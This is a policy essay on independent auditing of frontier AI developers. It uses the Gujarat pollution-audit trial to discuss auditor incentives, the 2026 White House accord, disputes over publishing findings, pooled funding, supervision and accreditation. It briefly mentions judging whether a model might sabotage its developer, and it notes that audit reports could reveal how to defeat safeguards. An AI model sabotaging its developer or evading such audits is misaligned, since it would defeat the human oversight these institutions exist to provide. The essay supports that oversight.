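Weak incentives may explain why PwC approved Facebook's privacy programme and why BDO gave no conclusion on so many of X's duties. Cases like these can't show whether incentives were the cause, because the auditors and regulators also had different evidence and asked different questions. A randomised trial can isolate the effect of incentives, and the best one studied audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 industrial plants, then compared the results with the other half.

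### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator an audit every year. In the trial's sample, each plant chose and paid the private firm that audited it. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, team members needed relevant degrees, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

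Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The trial changed four things at once.

| | Old system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, $900 |
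| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats |

The researchers also repeated some readings at plants that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

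The changes made false reports of this kind about 80% less likely. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and a given firm reported higher pollution at the plants it had been assigned than at the plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest firms. But some false reporting continued. In the trial group, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

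Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten.

The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can still offer a side payment to an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings. Checks do less good if auditors can still get more work by being known as lenient. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

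### How much of this applies to AI?

The trial is strong evidence that auditors may bias their findings in a company's favor when the company can replace them. Observational research on credit ratings supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by companies probably had more business at stake. X's change of auditor after FTI's critical report also fits this pattern, although X may have had other reasons.

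The 80% figure is specific to Gujarat, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI auditors.

An accuracy bonus makes more sense for the parts of an AI audit that a second team can repeat. A second team could measure the same chimney about ten days later with the same equipment, and an AI auditor's test scores and log samples can be repeated similarly if the company keeps the version that was tested. But no measurement can check a judgement that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer, and two careful teams could disagree about it. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team on such questions might only encourage them to give conventional answers.

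The market for AI audits is also tiny. In Gujarat, with 20% of readings repeated, an auditor who falsified ten had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8^10). If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would check only about one developer a year. It would be better to repeat 20% of the tests within every audit.

Removing the fee also wouldn't make AI evaluators independent. METR takes no payment from developers, but it still holds back at times to protect its access. For AI, a guaranteed right of access may therefore matter more than central payment.

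Honest audit reports changed how plants in Gujarat behaved partly because the regulator could punish them. An AI auditor's report may go only to the company's board, and not to a regulator with that power.

### What the White House accord promises

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of protection at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

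- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

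The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

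This order is awkward for the auditor, who could be hired a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor needs to know the criteria before agreeing to the work, because a firm that signs first has little leverage if the standards turn out to be vague. The dates also apply only to hiring an auditor, not to finishing an audit.

The auditor's task is also worded narrowly. According to the Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the accord calls for checking whether controls are "operating as intended", which leaves out whether they are well designed.

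Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise, one by hiring a team of specialists with months of access and the other by hiring the consultancy that designed its controls. The accord also leaves each company to choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the trial, and none of its four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

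### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". A letter backed by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

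Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), however, cites two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company could take its methods to a rival.

Both companies partly defended seeking control over audits. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Radar Digital adds that the talks involved editorial restrictions until October, so the final contracts may be less restrictive than the companies' opening demands.

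The companies have good reason to protect some information. An evaluator who spends months inside a developer may learn training methods worth a great deal to a competitor, and a report that explains how to defeat a safeguard could help criminals. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The company shouldn't be the only one to decide what information to withhold.

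A right of approval can also influence a report even if the company never uses it. An evaluator who expects an argument over a paragraph may soften it in the first draft, and readers would see no redaction. Anthropic's rule may affect new evaluators most, since they have the least reputation to bargain with.

Financial auditors avoid much of this problem because their published opinion is short and reveals few secrets. AI auditors could do something similar by splitting their reports into two parts. The company could not edit or block the first part, which would contain the conclusion, the scope and a list of what the auditor couldn't examine. It could ask for cuts to the second part, the supporting evidence, and a neutral person with access to the full text would settle disputes. The auditor would mark each cut and state whether the missing material changes the conclusion. METR already does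 some of this voluntarily.

Reuters also reports two proposed measures against leaks. One is to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work. This could stop them from copying files, but staff are unlikely to criticise their employer in an interview while a colleague watches, so observers should stay out of interviews.

The other measure would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If it applied only to individuals, an evaluation organisation could assign different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, none could embed teams at several developers and compare what they saw.

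### Taking the choice away from the developer

The remedy closest to the Gujarat trial is a shared fund that every frontier developer would pay into. An independent administrator would choose the auditors and pay them a set fee from the fund, so a developer could no longer replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one.

The cost of audits shouldn't be a serious obstacle for the largest companies. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, auditing all six signatories at AAL-2 would cost at least $6 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of one large training run.

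Finding the auditors is harder. At the pace of METR's eleven-week project at Anthropic, answering five questions about each of the six companies would take about 19 specialists a year. That many probably exist, but if only two or three organisations can do the work, the result of a random draw would be fairly predictable. The draw could also assign a cybersecurity team to examine biological risks. The administrator could instead draw from a shortlist for each subject and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

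The fee also has to be high enough to keep good auditors in the business. An earlier draft of the Gujarat paper, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), reports that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses to focus on environmental consulting. AI auditors could easily do the same, since developers and their customers can pay well for advice.

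The main objection to a pool is that the industry or the government could capture the administrator, who would now appoint the auditors. The Gujarat trial can't settle this, because the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, and did so for only two years. A permanent administrator would face much more pressure.

### Checking the auditors

A supervisory body could inspect auditors without choosing them. It could be modelled on the PCAOB, the audit regulator the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. An AI equivalent could pick audits at random, read the working papers, repeat some of the tests and publish its findings. It could also bar a firm that approved claims without enough evidence. This would supply the independent checks that were part of the Gujarat package.

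Companies still paid their own auditors after Congress created the PCAOB. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted in any sector that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

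A supervisor also competes with auditors and developers for the same scarce experts, and it may lose its independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A supervisor that answered to the White House could come under pressure not to embarrass companies whose voluntary promises the president had celebrated, though the request doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result. Fixed terms for the supervisor's leaders and funding from a levy would help protect its independence.

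Accreditation is less ambitious. An accreditor checks that a firm has qualified staff, sound methods and conflict-of-interest rules before the firm can sell audits. Desai calls for minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Accreditation would help buyers rule out firms with no relevant skills, and accreditors could start quickly because they already supervise certifiers.

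Desai's firm, Schellman, would profit if buyers came to expect accreditation, as would other assessment firms that already have it. That doesn't make the argument wrong. The audits in Gujarat are a better reason to doubt it, because the audit teams there were certified and had the required degrees but still misreported the results. An accreditor that examined paperwork but never repeated a test could approve a firm that was misreporting its results too.

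Accreditation could also encourage box-ticking, because checking that an auditor followed a method is easier than checking that the method found the real danger. Strict rules written for accounting firms might exclude a small non-profit with better technical skills. Desai herself warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers. Accreditors could reduce these problems by testing how many planted faults applicants find in a system.

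Cooling-off periods require people and firms to wait before moving between working for a developer and evaluating it. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently, and a consultancy that designed a company's controls has a reason to find them effective. American law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

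In AI, the same few people often have experience on both sides of an audit, so a long ban could remove the most capable auditors or discourage people from becoming auditors. For individuals, weighing recent contracts case by case, as the European Commission must, seems better than a ban. A firm that designed the controls under audit should face a stricter rule, because it would be judging its own work. Time limits alone aren't enough. Auditors in Gujarat misreported many readings even though a three-year limit on auditing the same plant was in force.

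### An industry body or an act of Congress?

Developers may set up the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed. The talks began before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The accord's six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

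An industry body would have money and expert staff from the start, and it could update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. Members might also give it incident reports that they would hesitate to give a regulator that could fine them.

One objection to a standards body run by AI companies is that the companies being tested would write the tests. They could set a standard that they all already meet, or one that is needlessly expensive for a new competitor. One proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that authority and approves its rules. A voluntary AI body without such a supervisor would be much weaker. It might not include all the major developers, since Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies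 have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Competition law is another risk. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally coordinated to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit doesn't concern a standards body, and a court may reject it. But rivals that agree on a test that delays all their releases could face similar claims. A law that authorised the body and put it under public supervision would reduce that risk.

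Congress could start from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. A law could give auditors a right to enter and to publish their findings, and a developer couldn't withdraw that right after a bad result. No voluntary scheme can guarantee this.

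A law that listed particular AI tests could be out of date within a year. A safer law would specify who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may see and publish, and who repeats the work, and would let a supervised technical body revise the tests.

The six signatories could adopt some of these terms without waiting for Congress. Before 31 December, each could leave the choice of auditor to its independent directors, sign a contract for several years that the company can't end because of an unwelcome finding, and set aside money for a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Each could also publish the contract's terms on access, fees and editing, so that outsiders could judge the auditor's independence before reading the conclusion.
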